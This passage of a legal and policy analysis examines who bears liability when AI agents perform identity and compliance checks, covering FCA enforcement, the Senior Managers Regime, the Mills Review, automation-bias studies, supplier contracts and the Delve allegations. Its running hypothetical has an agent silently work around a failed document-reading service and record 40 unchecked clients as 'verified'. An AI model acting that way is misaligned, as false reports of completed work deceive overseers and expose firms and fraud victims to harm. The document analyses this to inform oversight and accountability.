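The FCA considers reporting, co-operation and repair earlier, when it assesses what makes a breach better or worse. Metro's co-operation was "materially above the Authority's expectations", and it had spent heavily on improvements. The FCA weighed this against a previous fine for an unrelated breach, its own published guidance and its penalties against other banks, then left the figure unchanged. It also left the figure unchanged for Starling, which had co-operated fully and told the FCA about the sanctions fault 17 days after finding it.

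The FCA's method starts from a percentage of revenue. The FCA chose 15% for each bank, and that choice mattered far more to both than the step that followed.

| | Metro Bank | Starling |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of revenue during the breach | £317.6 million | £167.9 million |
| After a reduction to make the penalty proportionate | £23.8 million | £40.0 million |
| After the 30% settlement discount | £16.7 million | £28.0 million |
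| Profit from the breach, with interest | None identified | £0.96 million |

The FCA cited proportionality and previous cases as its reasons for the reductions. Good conduct might have influenced its judgement at this stage, but the FCA did not say so. The FCA also took into account that Starling had opened 54,359 accounts in breach of a ban on new high-risk business, so the two penalties are not directly comparable.

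The Central Bank of Ireland treated Coinbase Europe's late notification of a monitoring failure as an aggravating factor. Senior managers knew about the failure by May 2023, but the company did not tell the central bank until November, and in the meantime it kept blaming its delays on a surge in customers. The central bank considered a backlog caused by growth a very different risk from a fault in the monitoring of high-risk activity.

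The formation firm could make the same mistake by telling HMRC that it had "some outstanding checks" when it knew the agent had recorded them as done. HMRC must consider a firm's co-operation and its previous breaches when it sets a penalty, so the firm could lose credit for co-operation by giving a misleading account, even if each sentence was literally true.

Firms will also find it harder to plead ignorance as these cases accumulate. According to Penningtons' *Recent FCA financial crime enforcement actions*, the FCA has added the lessons from the Starling case to its financial crime guide. The FCA counted earlier publications of this kind against Metro.

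### Where an AI agent differs from older software

These cases are a good comparison for the firm's management. The firms assumed that a control was running because they had seen no sign that it wasn't, and managers can easily assume the same about an agent. A low failure rate also gives a firm little protection, since Metro's software missed only about 6% of transactions.

The Metro Bank and Coinbase cases are a weaker guide to investigating an agent's missed checks. Metro's fault was uniform, so once the bank understood the fault, it could use a rule to identify the roughly 166,000 affected accounts. Coinbase's sister company could run old transactions through the corrected software. An agent's failures may be scattered among its files, with no rule for finding them. If the firm runs the agent again on the same clients, the agent may perform every check correctly, but that wouldn't show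 what it did the first time. The supplier may also have changed the model since.

Older software usually left a visible gap as well. Starling had no alerts, and Metro had folders full of rejected records. The formation firm has an entry for each of its 1,000 clients. If the agent also writes a short explanation for each client, each of the 40 unchecked files will contain as much text as a checked one, and there will be no gap like the one that exposed Starling's fault.

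These differences can be exaggerated. The 40 false entries all date from one outage, so their timestamps would identify them. Agents also tend to leave more detailed logs than a bank's data feed did in 2016. Tracing the failures depends largely on whether the firm kept those logs and obtained receipts from outside parties.

It is harder to show that an agent has been fixed. Metro could point to a corrected date and a fall in rejected transactions from 1.35 million to 438. A firm that rewrites its agent's instructions can show only that the agent has skipped fewer checks in tests, and a supervisor might reasonably doubt that this will continue. Blocking any entry that lacks a receipt would be more convincing, because it takes the decision away from the agent.

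## Managers and staff who sign off the agent's work

Firms usually have a person approve an agent's entries before doing anything they cannot easily undo. At the formation firm, a manager approved the 40 clients in a batch. The law can punish individuals as well as firms, but it does so less readily. Even where the firm is strictly liable, a person is usually liable only if they were careless or knew something was wrong.

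### Senior managers of financial firms

Britain's most developed rules on personal responsibility cover banks, insurers and other businesses authorised under financial services law. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each firm makes named individuals responsible for the main parts of its business and records this in a "statement of responsibilities". The FCA approves these individuals and knows which of them to question if something goes wrong in one of those areas.

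To penalise a senior manager for the firm's breach, the FCA has to prove four things:

- the person was a senior manager at the time
- the firm broke a regulatory requirement
- the person was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach happened
- the person did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid it

In 2013 Parliament legislated to shift the burden of proof to managers, who would have had to show that they took reasonable steps, but it repealed the provision in 2016 before it took effect. Addleshaw Goddard describe a second ground for action, a conduct code that requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure their part of the business is controlled effectively and complies with the rules.

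The FCA says in its guidance that it will compare the manager with a competent person in the same job at the same time, without hindsight. Under the code, senior managers must also delegate only to an "appropriate person" and oversee that person effectively. An AI agent is not a person, so the delegation rule does not fit it well, but the rule on effective control readily covers it.

The most useful precedent comes from TSB, a retail bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018, after which many of them could not use their accounts. The supplier had confirmed in writing that it was ready for the move, but Carlos Abarca, then TSB's chief information officer, had not made sure that the bank properly examined the basis for that confirmation. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined him £81,620. An agent's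 "verified" is the same kind of assurance, so a senior manager at a bank who accepted thousands of such entries without asking what they were based on would be in a similar position.

British regulators have not created a separate senior manager role for AI, so responsibility depends on how each firm has divided its business. A bank's chief operations officer might answer for the agent as technology, and its money-laundering reporting officer for the checks the agent performs. Some firms have complained that holding managers accountable for AI they do not fully understand is too burdensome. According to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), the FCA considers it reasonable to expect senior managers to have that understanding.

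Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reported in July that a bill before the House of Lords would remove the regime's more prescriptive requirements from statute, and that Royal Assent was expected by the end of the year.

### Managers in other firms

HMRC supervises the formation firm, and the Senior Managers Regime does not cover it. Under the 2017 Regulations, if the firm commits an offence, an officer is also guilty if they consented to it or connived in it, or if it happened through their neglect. HMRC can impose a civil penalty on an officer only if they were "knowingly concerned" in the breach. A careless director who knew nothing about the 40 clients is therefore more exposed to prosecution than to a civil penalty.

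The manager who approved the batch may not be senior enough for either. In *R v Boal* (1992), fire inspectors found serious breaches at Foyles, a London bookshop, while the general manager was on holiday and his assistant, Francis Boal, was in charge. The fire safety law then in force made a "manager" liable for the company's offence if it resulted from their neglect. The Court of Appeal quashed Boal's convictions because Parliament had meant people with real authority over company policy, not everyone who runs part of the business day to day. Statutes define "officer" differently, but a court might well take the same view of someone whose job is to approve files.

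That manager is probably most exposed under company law. The basic false-statement offence applies to anyone who delivers a false statement to Companies House or causes its delivery, even if they did not know it was false. The manager would have to rely on a reasonable excuse, and could have a better one than the firm. If the firm chose the agent, kept its logs from the manager and told the manager to approve its output, the manager has done little wrong.

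### Money-laundering reporting officers

A regulated firm with more than one person in it must appoint a "nominated officer", often called the money-laundering reporting officer, to receive staff's suspicions and decide whether to report them to the National Crime Agency. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, this officer commits an offence by failing to report when an internal disclosure gives them knowledge, suspicion or reasonable grounds for suspicion of money laundering. An officer who honestly suspected nothing can therefore be guilty if the disclosure gave them reasonable grounds for suspicion. The maximum sentence is five years. Other staff in regulated firms commit a similar offence if they fail to pass on what they learn at work.

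An AI agent can weaken this system without anyone noticing. A clerk who thinks a passport looks wrong has a personal duty to tell the nominated officer, but an agent has no such duty. If it simply records "verified", the officer receives no disclosure to act on. The Act also assumes that a person makes the disclosure, so it is unclear whether an automated alert would count. Firms would be wise to treat such an alert as a disclosure.

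At banks and other authorised firms, the reporting officer is also a senior manager. In 2016 the FCA fined Steven Smith, who held the role at Sonali Bank (UK), £17,900 and barred him from similar work. He had told the board that the bank's controls were working, although internal auditors had warned otherwise. The FCA accepted that he was overworked but criticised him for failing to press senior management for more staff. A reporting officer who supervises an agent could face the same criticism if they knew nobody had time to examine its files.

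### Personal offences under the Online Safety Act

A website's employees do not commit an offence under the Online Safety Act merely because an agent skipped an age check. The personal offences mainly concern information given to Ofcom. When Ofcom formally demands information, it can require the company to name a senior manager able to ensure that the company complies. If the company then commits an offence by ignoring the demand, or by knowingly or recklessly giving a false answer, a named manager who failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent this is also guilty. The maximum sentence is two years.

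Suppose Ofcom asks the adult website from the earlier example how many visitors had a face scan last month, and the company copies the total from the agent's records. If nobody had reason to doubt the records, the company has probably not committed an offence, so neither has the manager. If staff knew about the outage and sent the figure anyway, the company and the manager could both be prosecuted. The named manager therefore has a strong reason to check the agent's total against the face-scanning company's invoices before answering.

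Company officers can also be liable if, through their consent, connivance or neglect, the provider disobeys certain Ofcom child-protection orders. By then, Ofcom has already found the breach and told the company how to fix it.

### The Mills Review's five human roles

In January 2026 the FCA launched a review of how AI could change retail financial services by 2030, led by Sheldon Mills, one of its senior executives. His report, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), appeared in July and drew on 140 written submissions. It ranks uses of AI by what the human still does. Mills uses "operator" to mean a person using AI as a tool, whereas the DRCF uses it to mean an agent that runs a whole workflow.

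| Human role | What the AI does | Example from compliance work | How the Senior Managers Regime copes, according to Mills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on demand | Summarises a customer's identity file | Operates effectively |
| Collaborator | Plans and works with the human | Builds a money-laundering case file with an investigator | Operates effectively |
| Consultant | Leads and recommends, and the human decides | Sorts alerts and proposes which to escalate | Operates effectively, but may need real human challenge |
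| Approver | Prepares the action, and the human authorises it | Drafts a suspicious activity report for an analyst to approve | Increasing complexity, because oversight is harder |
| Observer | Acts within set limits, and the human monitors | Pursues investigations and adapts its detection methods | Pressure point, because human control is hard to evidence |

The Mills review says legal accountability "remains clear but harder to exercise", even for observers. In practice, a named manager may be responsible for thousands of decisions made by a model that has changed since the firm tested it, and may have trouble showing what they did to control it.

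The five roles come from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 academic essay by Feng and colleagues. Berchem explains in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* that, at the essay's approver level, the agent turns to its user when it cannot resolve an obstacle or needs a signature for something consequential. Feng and colleagues warn that a disengaged user may slide into "meaningless rubber stamping". An observer-level agent instead keeps trying to solve the obstacle or changes its approach to avoid it.

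When the reading service failed, the agent worked around the failure without telling anyone, and the formation firm's manager received 40 finished results. The firm thought the manager was an approver, but signing at the end was not meaningful approval because the failure, the one event that needed human judgement, had already passed.

### What the review recommends on reasonable steps

No firm that took part in the review asked for a different accountability model, though many were unsure how to comply as they automated more work. Mills recommends keeping the regime and having the FCA clarify how senior managers can demonstrate reasonable steps when AI acts with more autonomy. According to the review, firms should be able to show that they monitor how the system behaves, keep testing it after deployment, detect when it goes outside its limits, and respond to the problems they find. The review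 does not define reasonable steps itself.

Mills also calls human review "not a simple safeguard", because reviewers may be overloaded, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model. A firm has to specify what the reviewer should do, what they see, when they can intervene, and how they record and escalate a challenge, not just say that a person is "in the loop". The formation firm would struggle to meet most of these requirements, because its manager saw only a name and the word "verified", and nobody had said what would justify refusing to approve.

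The Mills Review's proposals are recommendations to the FCA's board, not rules. In *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), A&O Shearman expects the regime to stay as it is, with clarification to follow, and advises firms to prepare for questions about senior managers' accountability for AI-enabled processes.

### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

The FCA had promised examples of good and poor practice by the end of 2026. It published them in *AI in financial services* (FCA, 2026) on 19 October and updated the document on 1 December. The examples come from its supervision, its meetings with firms and its testing programmes. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), a republished briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists their subjects as treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Identity checks are not a separate subject, so a bank has to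 work out from the governance material what to do about an agent that verifies customers.

On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026), a page setting out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA warning on agentic AI* (Professional Adviser, 2026) reports the FCA's reminder that regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA also wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers.

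David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the October examples shed little light on what the FCA expects. That might worry a senior manager, because the FCA can still cite the examples later as a warning, as it did with its earlier publications in the Metro Bank case. The FCA has detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 firms, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect supervision and enforcement to follow.

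### When human involvement counts in data protection law

Meaningful human oversight means review by a person with the time, information, skill and authority to overturn the agent's output. British data protection law has a similar test. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the firm must tell them about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

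Under the ICO's guidance on AI, written for the older version of the rule, a reviewer must play an active part, not a token one, have the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation, and weigh that recommendation against all the available data. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, the ICO says the law may treat their decisions as solely automated. The formation firm's manager would probably fail this test, because the batch screen gave them nothing to weigh.

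The firm might not avoid liability by arguing that the agent's entry was only an input to the manager's decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA was itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. British courts need not follow that judgment but may take it into account.

Stricter limits apply when a significant decision depends even partly on sensitive data, such as the biometric data used to match a client's face to a passport. A firm that makes such a decision without meaningful human involvement needs the client's explicit consent or a specific legal basis. Signing off without a real review could therefore put the firm in breach of data protection law as well as the verification rules. The test of meaningful human involvement is designed to protect the person being checked, not to catch impostors, so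 it is most useful to a genuine client whom the agent wrongly refuses.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on the company that builds a "high-risk" AI system and the company that uses it, not on the individuals who oversee it. Article 14 requires the builder to design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

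They were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law has since moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

Even then, they will not apply to most identity checks. Annex III covers remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd, but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, a one-to-one comparison the Act calls "biometric verification". An agent that only compares a client's face with their own passport is therefore outside this part of the list. A product that also searched for the face in a database of suspected fraudsters might not meet the "sole purpose" condition.

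It is less certain whether Annex III covers facial age estimation. Annex III also covers systems that sort people by protected characteristics inferred from their bodies, and EU law treats age as a protected characteristic in many contexts. A regulator could therefore decide that it covers a face scan that sorts visitors into adults and children.

An EU company-formation firm could have no duty under the AI Act to oversee the AI agent that checks its clients' identities. The money-laundering rules that apply from July 2027 could still require human intervention before the firm accepts a client.

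### How well people review automated output

The legal tests assume that a suitable person with enough information will catch mistakes, but experiments suggest that such people often don't. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists classified only 46% of scans correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82% when it was right. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%.

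Training in AI is not a full remedy either. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the other half.

The design of the review task also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 2,784 people who reviewed an AI's suggestions for labelling images. Participants who had to correct every error they flagged became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. A compliance manager often faces the same incentive, since approving a file takes one click and refusing it may mean an hour of emails.

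Checking faces is hard even without a machine's suggestion. White and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested Australian passport officers, who accepted 14% of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them. Papesh and Goldinger (2014) found in four experiments that people missed a larger share of mismatched faces when 10% of pairs were mismatched than when half were. Second looks did not remove the effect. Impostors were much rarer at the formation firm, at one client in 1,000.

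These experiments measure judgement about images, whereas the formation firm's manager needed only to notice that a document was missing. That should be far easier if the screen shows the reading service's reply, or a blank in its place. If the screen shows only "verified", even a skilled manager cannot tell from it that the document is missing.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

Direct evidence on agents comes mostly from programming. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission to act. Most of those requests may have deserved approval. At the formation firm, a manager who approved everything without looking would have been right about 960 files in 1,000. A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence of carelessness by itself, but it does mean that a reviewer gets little practice at refusing.

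Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. In Mills's terms, they were moving from approver to observer, and perhaps watching more intelligently. A programmer can usually see quickly whether code works, but a false "verified" entry produces no visible fault, so a compliance manager who made the same move would have fewer signs that they needed to step in.

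### A thousand files in a day

If the formation firm's manager has to sign off all 1,000 clients in one eight-hour day, each file gets 28.8 seconds, with no breaks. That is perhaps enough time to glance at a photograph. Opening the passport image, comparing the face, finding the reading service's reply and making sure it belongs to the right client might take three minutes. At that pace, 1,000 files would take 50 hours, or more than six working days.

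The firm could give the manager fewer files to review. A random sample of 50 would probably include at least one of the 40, and the manager would have almost ten minutes for each file. Alternatively, ordinary software could compare the entries with the reading service's receipts and send the manager only the 40 files with no match. The manager would then have 12 minutes for each, and all of them would need attention.

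The 1,000 signatures are probably the least effective of the three controls, though they look the most impressive. They also create a record that a named person approved every client, which may count against that person if a regulator later asks how they approved each one in 29 seconds.

### Does the reviewer just absorb the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this problem by comparing the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and the company behind it by letting blame fall on the nearest human, who may have had little control. Other critics call such a person a "liability sponge". One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after iced-up speed sensors caused the autopilot to disconnect. The pilots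 had to take over suddenly in confusing conditions, and much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes.

Ben Green takes the criticism further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies and argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. Requiring oversight can therefore make a bad system look safe and let the agency that chose it shift responsibility to front-line staff. Green would make the agency show beforehand that oversight works. For the formation firm, that would mean planting false files in the queue and seeing whether the manager found them.

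Defenders of personal liability reply that someone with power must have something to lose. A firm may treat fines as a cost of growth, and Mills suggests that personal accountability could stop firms from "internalising regulatory sanctions as a priced risk rather than a constraint". A senior manager who could lose their career has a reason to demand a better screen, more reviewers or a slower launch. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation of the regime, about 95% of surveyed firms said it had improved individuals' behaviour. Firms have an obvious reason to say this to their regulator, so the figure is only modest support.

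The arguments for and against liability are largely about different people. The argument for liability is convincing for a director who decides how many reviewers to hire and whether the agent may record a pass without a receipt, but weak for an employee who has one day to review 1,000 files and a button marked "approve all". British law mostly distinguishes between them sensibly, through the Senior Managers Regime and cases such as *Boal*, although the basic false-statement offence at Companies House could still apply to the employee. The employer can also dismiss the employee without a regulator's approval.

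Steven Smith's case suggests that someone between those two positions should tell their superiors clearly when they need help. Being overworked did not excuse Smith, because he had not done this clearly enough. A reviewer who writes to the directors that nobody can properly check 1,000 files in a day takes a reasonable step and makes it much harder for the directors to say later that they did not know.

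## Suppliers, victims and insurers: who finally pays

When HMRC penalises the formation firm for its 40 missing checks, the firm has to pay even if its supplier caused the problem. It can then try to recover the money from the supplier, the model developer or an insurer. The people the impostor harmed may also sue, most likely choosing whichever company can afford to pay. The firm and the victims will probably still bear a good deal of their own losses.

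### What suppliers promise

The main terms in a supplier's contract that can help the firm are warranties and indemnities. A warranty is a promise that something is true, for example that the agent never records a pass without a reply from the reading service. If the promise is false, the firm can claim damages for the loss it proves. An indemnity is a promise to cover a particular loss, such as the cost of checking clients again, and is usually easier to enforce. Other terms protect the supplier. A cap limits the total it has to pay, and an exclusion removes its liability for whole types of loss.

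Standard terms for AI models tend to favour the supplier. Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 disclaimed any promise that outputs would be accurate, complete or error-free. They made customers responsible for deciding whether an output suited their purpose and where a human should review it. They also capped most liability at the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, and OpenAI's business terms that year had a similar cap. Both companies promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims, but neither gave a similar indemnity for a false compliance record.

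Suppliers of the tools that agents call also commonly cap their liability. Amazon Web Services sells face-matching software that firms build into identity checks, and its standard agreement limits its liability to what the customer paid for the service in the 12 months before the liability arose. The American list price in 2025 was a tenth of a cent per comparison, so if a firm made 1,000 comparisons in those 12 months and used the service for nothing else, Amazon's liability would be capped at about $1.

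Suppose the formation firm pays its supplier £15,000 a year, and the 40 false entries cost it £20,000 in repeat checks and legal fees, a £60,000 penalty and £250,000 in compensation to customers. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at 12 months' fees, the firm would bear at least £315,000 of its £330,000 loss. The firm's own liability has no such cap, because the 2017 Regulations set no maximum for HMRC's penalties.

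The supplier can reasonably defend its liability cap because it charges £15 a client, does not choose the clients and cannot stop a manager from approving a batch unread. A large bank may be able to negotiate a higher cap, but a small formation firm will probably have to accept the standard terms or find another supplier.

English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap in a supplier's standard terms under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. In *St Albans v International Computers* (1996), faulty software overstated a council's population, so the council set its local tax too low. The supplier had capped its liability at £100,000 although it was insured for £50 million, and the courts held the cap unreasonable. Five years later, in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson*, the Court of Appeal upheld a software supplier's cap because experienced businesses had negotiated the contract. The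 Act's controls on such caps generally don't apply if the contract is validly governed by American law, as many AI suppliers' terms are.

### Passing on a regulatory fine

Even a generous indemnity may not cover the £60,000 penalty, because courts are reluctant to let a wrongdoer pass its punishment on to someone else. In *Safeway v Twigger* (2010), the supermarket chain sued former directors and employees to recover a penalty for price-fixing. The Court of Appeal stopped the claim because competition law had made the company personally responsible.

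The courts have been more lenient with people who broke a strict-liability rule innocently. In *Osman v J Ralph Moss* (1970), a motorist fined for driving uninsured recovered the fine from the brokers who had failed to tell him his policy was worthless. The formation firm would argue that it too had relied on a specialist. The older cases are less reliable guides since *Patel v Mirza* (2016), because judges now decide whether illegality bars a claim by weighing the purpose of the law that was broken and whether refusing the claim would be proportionate.

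HMRC cannot penalise a firm under the 2017 Regulations if it took all reasonable steps. A properly penalised firm will therefore struggle to present itself as an innocent party like the motorist. It has a better chance of recovering what it spent on repeat checks, because that spending repairs the damage and is not a punishment.

The FCA forbids the firms it regulates from insuring against its financial penalties, though they may insure their defence costs. That rule does not apply to a formation firm that only HMRC supervises, but a court could still refuse to enforce the firm's insurance against penalties on public policy grounds.

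### Claiming a contribution from the developer

If the firm has to compensate a victim, it may be able to recover part of the money from others, even those it has no contract with. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives the example of a retailer that loses millions in sales because its AI underestimates Christmas demand. The loss might fall on the retailer, the supplier of the application or the developer of the underlying model.

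The Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 allows someone who is liable for damage to recover part of the cost from anyone else liable for the same damage. In *New tech, old law*, Shoosmiths expects the NHS trust in the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's example to consider such a claim against the developer of its diagnostic tool. Mills & Reeve regards this as a helpful addition to the taskforce's final statement because it lets the party with the duty claim against the party at fault.

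The court divides the cost according to what is "just and equitable" given each party's responsibility. If the formation firm owed the customers £250,000 and a court held the developer 40% responsible, the developer would contribute £100,000. The developer might not be able to rely on the £15,000 cap, because that cap is in the firm's contract with the supplier. A claim against the supplier is more doubtful, because the 1978 Act lets the parties to a contract limit or exclude contribution between themselves.

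But the developer must itself be liable to the victims, and many claims would probably fail on that requirement. The customers have lost only money and may never have heard of the developer, so it may owe them no duty of care. The Act also does not cover the £60,000 penalty, because it is not damage that another person suffered.

Either side could rely on the taskforce's distinction between an agent's own acts and a criminal's misuse, since the formation firm's case involves both a false entry and a false passport. Pinsent Masons report that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. Slaughter and May add that a developer or deployer might still be liable for misuse if the AI was obviously dangerous or if they should have prevented the misuse.

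### What Delve sold

The closest commercial example so far is Delve, an American start-up that sold help with security certifications, which are not statutory identity checks. No court has found that Delve did anything wrong, but the dispute shows how quickly allegations that checks never happened can affect a vendor's customers and their own customers.

Delve mainly helped companies with SOC 2, a voluntary framework in which an independent accountant examines a company's security controls. Business customers often ask a vendor for a SOC 2 report before buying. Delve also offered help with ISO 27001, an international security standard, and with American health-privacy and European data protection law. It advertised AI agents that could collect evidence and write reports, and said its customers could finish in days.

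In March 2026 an anonymous customer alleged in *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026) that much of this was false. According to the article, Delve gave customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place and records of security exercises nobody carried out, and customers only had to click "accept". The customer also alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before the auditors had seen any evidence, and that the audit firms then signed them.

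The article relied on draft reports from a leaked spreadsheet. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained the same sentence about security software. Among them were 259 "Type II" reports, in which the auditor is supposed to test whether controls worked over a period. All 259 stated that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because there had been none, with the same word missing from that sentence. They also stated that no company had lost a customer or significantly changed its staff.

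Shared wording is weak evidence by itself, since auditors use templates. The presence of the same four untestable controls at 259 companies is much harder to explain. Most of the documents were drafts, though, and a real auditor could in principle have corrected them. deepdelver, an anonymous critic with a grievance, answers that the final reports for several customers, including the payments company Ziina, matched their drafts apart from the signature, but that is a small sample.

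In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, called the posts a smear campaign built on fabricated claims and cherry-picked screenshots. He said the evidence pointed to an attacker who had bought Delve's product under false pretences and stolen its data. He added that Delve's templates were only starting points and that the critics had ignored more than 600 automated tests. Theft would explain how the spreadsheet got out but would not make the reports in it more accurate. Kaushik apologised to customers for falling short of the company's standards, offered them free repeat audits and halted automation that involved the auditors' work.

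Even if the allegations are true, the cause was different from that in the formation firm's case. deepdelver describes a product with almost no AI, in which people chose the false text in advance, and nobody alleges that an agent unexpectedly skipped a test.

### Who has pursued Delve

Only one lawsuit that names Delve seems to be public. It arose from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models. In March 2026, hackers planted malicious code in the widely used open-source software LiteLLM, and Mercor was among the companies affected. LiteLLM had obtained its security certifications through Delve.

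Heidi White and Kristen Beltran sued Mercor, Delve and the company behind LiteLLM in a federal court in Texas. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, their amended complaint of 5 April repeats the claim of 494 fabricated reports and alleges that LiteLLM used its certifications to reassure companies such as Mercor. Law360's list of one lawyer's cases, *Aaron C. Christian (Dallas, TX)*, also records the suit under that date. At least three other class actions over the breach name only Mercor. The allegations are unproven.

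The claim against Delve depends on a long chain of causation, because Mercor used LiteLLM but was not a Delve customer. The plaintiffs would have to connect the allegedly worthless certification to the theft of their data, perhaps by showing that a proper audit would have made LiteLLM secure its publishing credentials, or that Mercor would not have used LiteLLM without the certification. LiteLLM later dropped Delve and said it would be recertified through a competitor. The plaintiffs treat this as an admission that the first certification was inadequate, but a company might do the same to reassure its users.

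There has been little official action. Analytics Drift found no formal step by a regulator as of 4 April 2026, and no later finding or penalty against Delve appears to be public. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed it from its programme. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, has guided the reviewers who inspect accounting firms on the risks of SOC 2 work done through outside platforms. In Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, AICPA vice-president Carl Mayes warns that some firms rely on these platforms "without applying the professional judgment required by our standards".

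Delve's customers may bear much of the cost. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that if the certifications were flawed, liability could rest with the companies that relied on them. A customer that promised its own clients a genuine SOC 2 audit might have broken that promise without knowing it. But deepdelver admits that their company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them. A firm in that position would have difficulty arguing in court that its vendor had deceived it about those policies.

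### Whether victims can sue in Britain

None of the three British verification regimes expressly lets a victim sue for a missing check. A court may infer such a right if Parliament imposed the duty to protect a limited class of people and meant them to be able to sue. Children are arguably such a class under the Online Safety Act, but Parliament gave Ofcom detailed powers to enforce the age duties, which suggests it did not intend to allow private claims as well. Customers defrauded by an impostor have an even weaker argument, because money-laundering checks and the companies register serve the public at large.

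Negligence is the obvious alternative, but the main obstacle is that the customers lost only money. In *Customs and Excise v Barclays* (2006), a bank let account holders withdraw funds that a court had ordered it to freeze. The House of Lords held that the bank owed no duty of care to the tax authority that had obtained the order. Failing to carry out a legal duty therefore does not automatically make someone liable to whoever loses money as a result.

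A customer might instead base a claim on the firm's statement that it had verified the director. Under *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), a person who takes responsibility for a statement can be liable to someone who reasonably relies on it. But the duty is narrow. In *Playboy Club v Banca Nazionale del Lavoro* (2018), a company asked a bank about a gambler without disclosing that it was asking for a casino. The bank wrongly vouched for the gambler, whose cheques turned out to be counterfeit. The Supreme Court held that the bank owed a duty only to the company that had asked, not to the casino. The formation firm made its statement to Companies House, and a stranger who later read the register has a more remote connection to the firm than the casino had to the bank.

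A person who suffers physical or psychiatric harm, such as a child whom an unchecked adult contacts on a children's website, is in a somewhat better position. English law does not usually make one person liable for failing to stop another's crime, but A&O Shearman note an exception in the taskforce's statement for a party that created the "source of danger" or otherwise assumed responsibility. A website that promised parents it verified every adult might have assumed responsibility.

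The person whose name the impostor used probably has the strongest claim against the formation firm. The firm falsely recorded that it had verified their identity, and the UK GDPR gives people a right to compensation for financial loss or distress caused by a breach of data protection law. The claimant would still have to prove the harm. The firm can avoid liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the harm.

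Some fraud victims can get their money back without suing anyone. Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers who are tricked into sending a bank transfer to a fraudster, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, so the impostor's bank would share the cost even if it had checked the account perfectly. The formation firm would owe nothing under the scheme. The scheme does not cover ordinary disputes over undelivered goods, so the customers would have to show that the business was a fraud.

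### Whether victims can sue in the United States

American courts have consistently refused to let private plaintiffs sue under the Bank Secrecy Act, the federal law behind banks' identity checks. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati said so in *AmSouth Bank v. Dale* (2004). Victims have therefore turned to state negligence law, where the result can vary by state.

In *Patrick v. Union State Bank* (1996), an impostor opened an account in Bridgette Patrick's name and wrote bad cheques on it, and the police arrested Patrick. Alabama's Supreme Court held that a bank owes the person in whose name an account is opened a duty to take reasonable care to make sure that the person opening it is not an impostor. South Carolina's Supreme Court disagreed in *Huggins v. Citibank* (2003). It accepted that banks could foresee identity theft but held that they owed no duty to victims who were not their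 customers.

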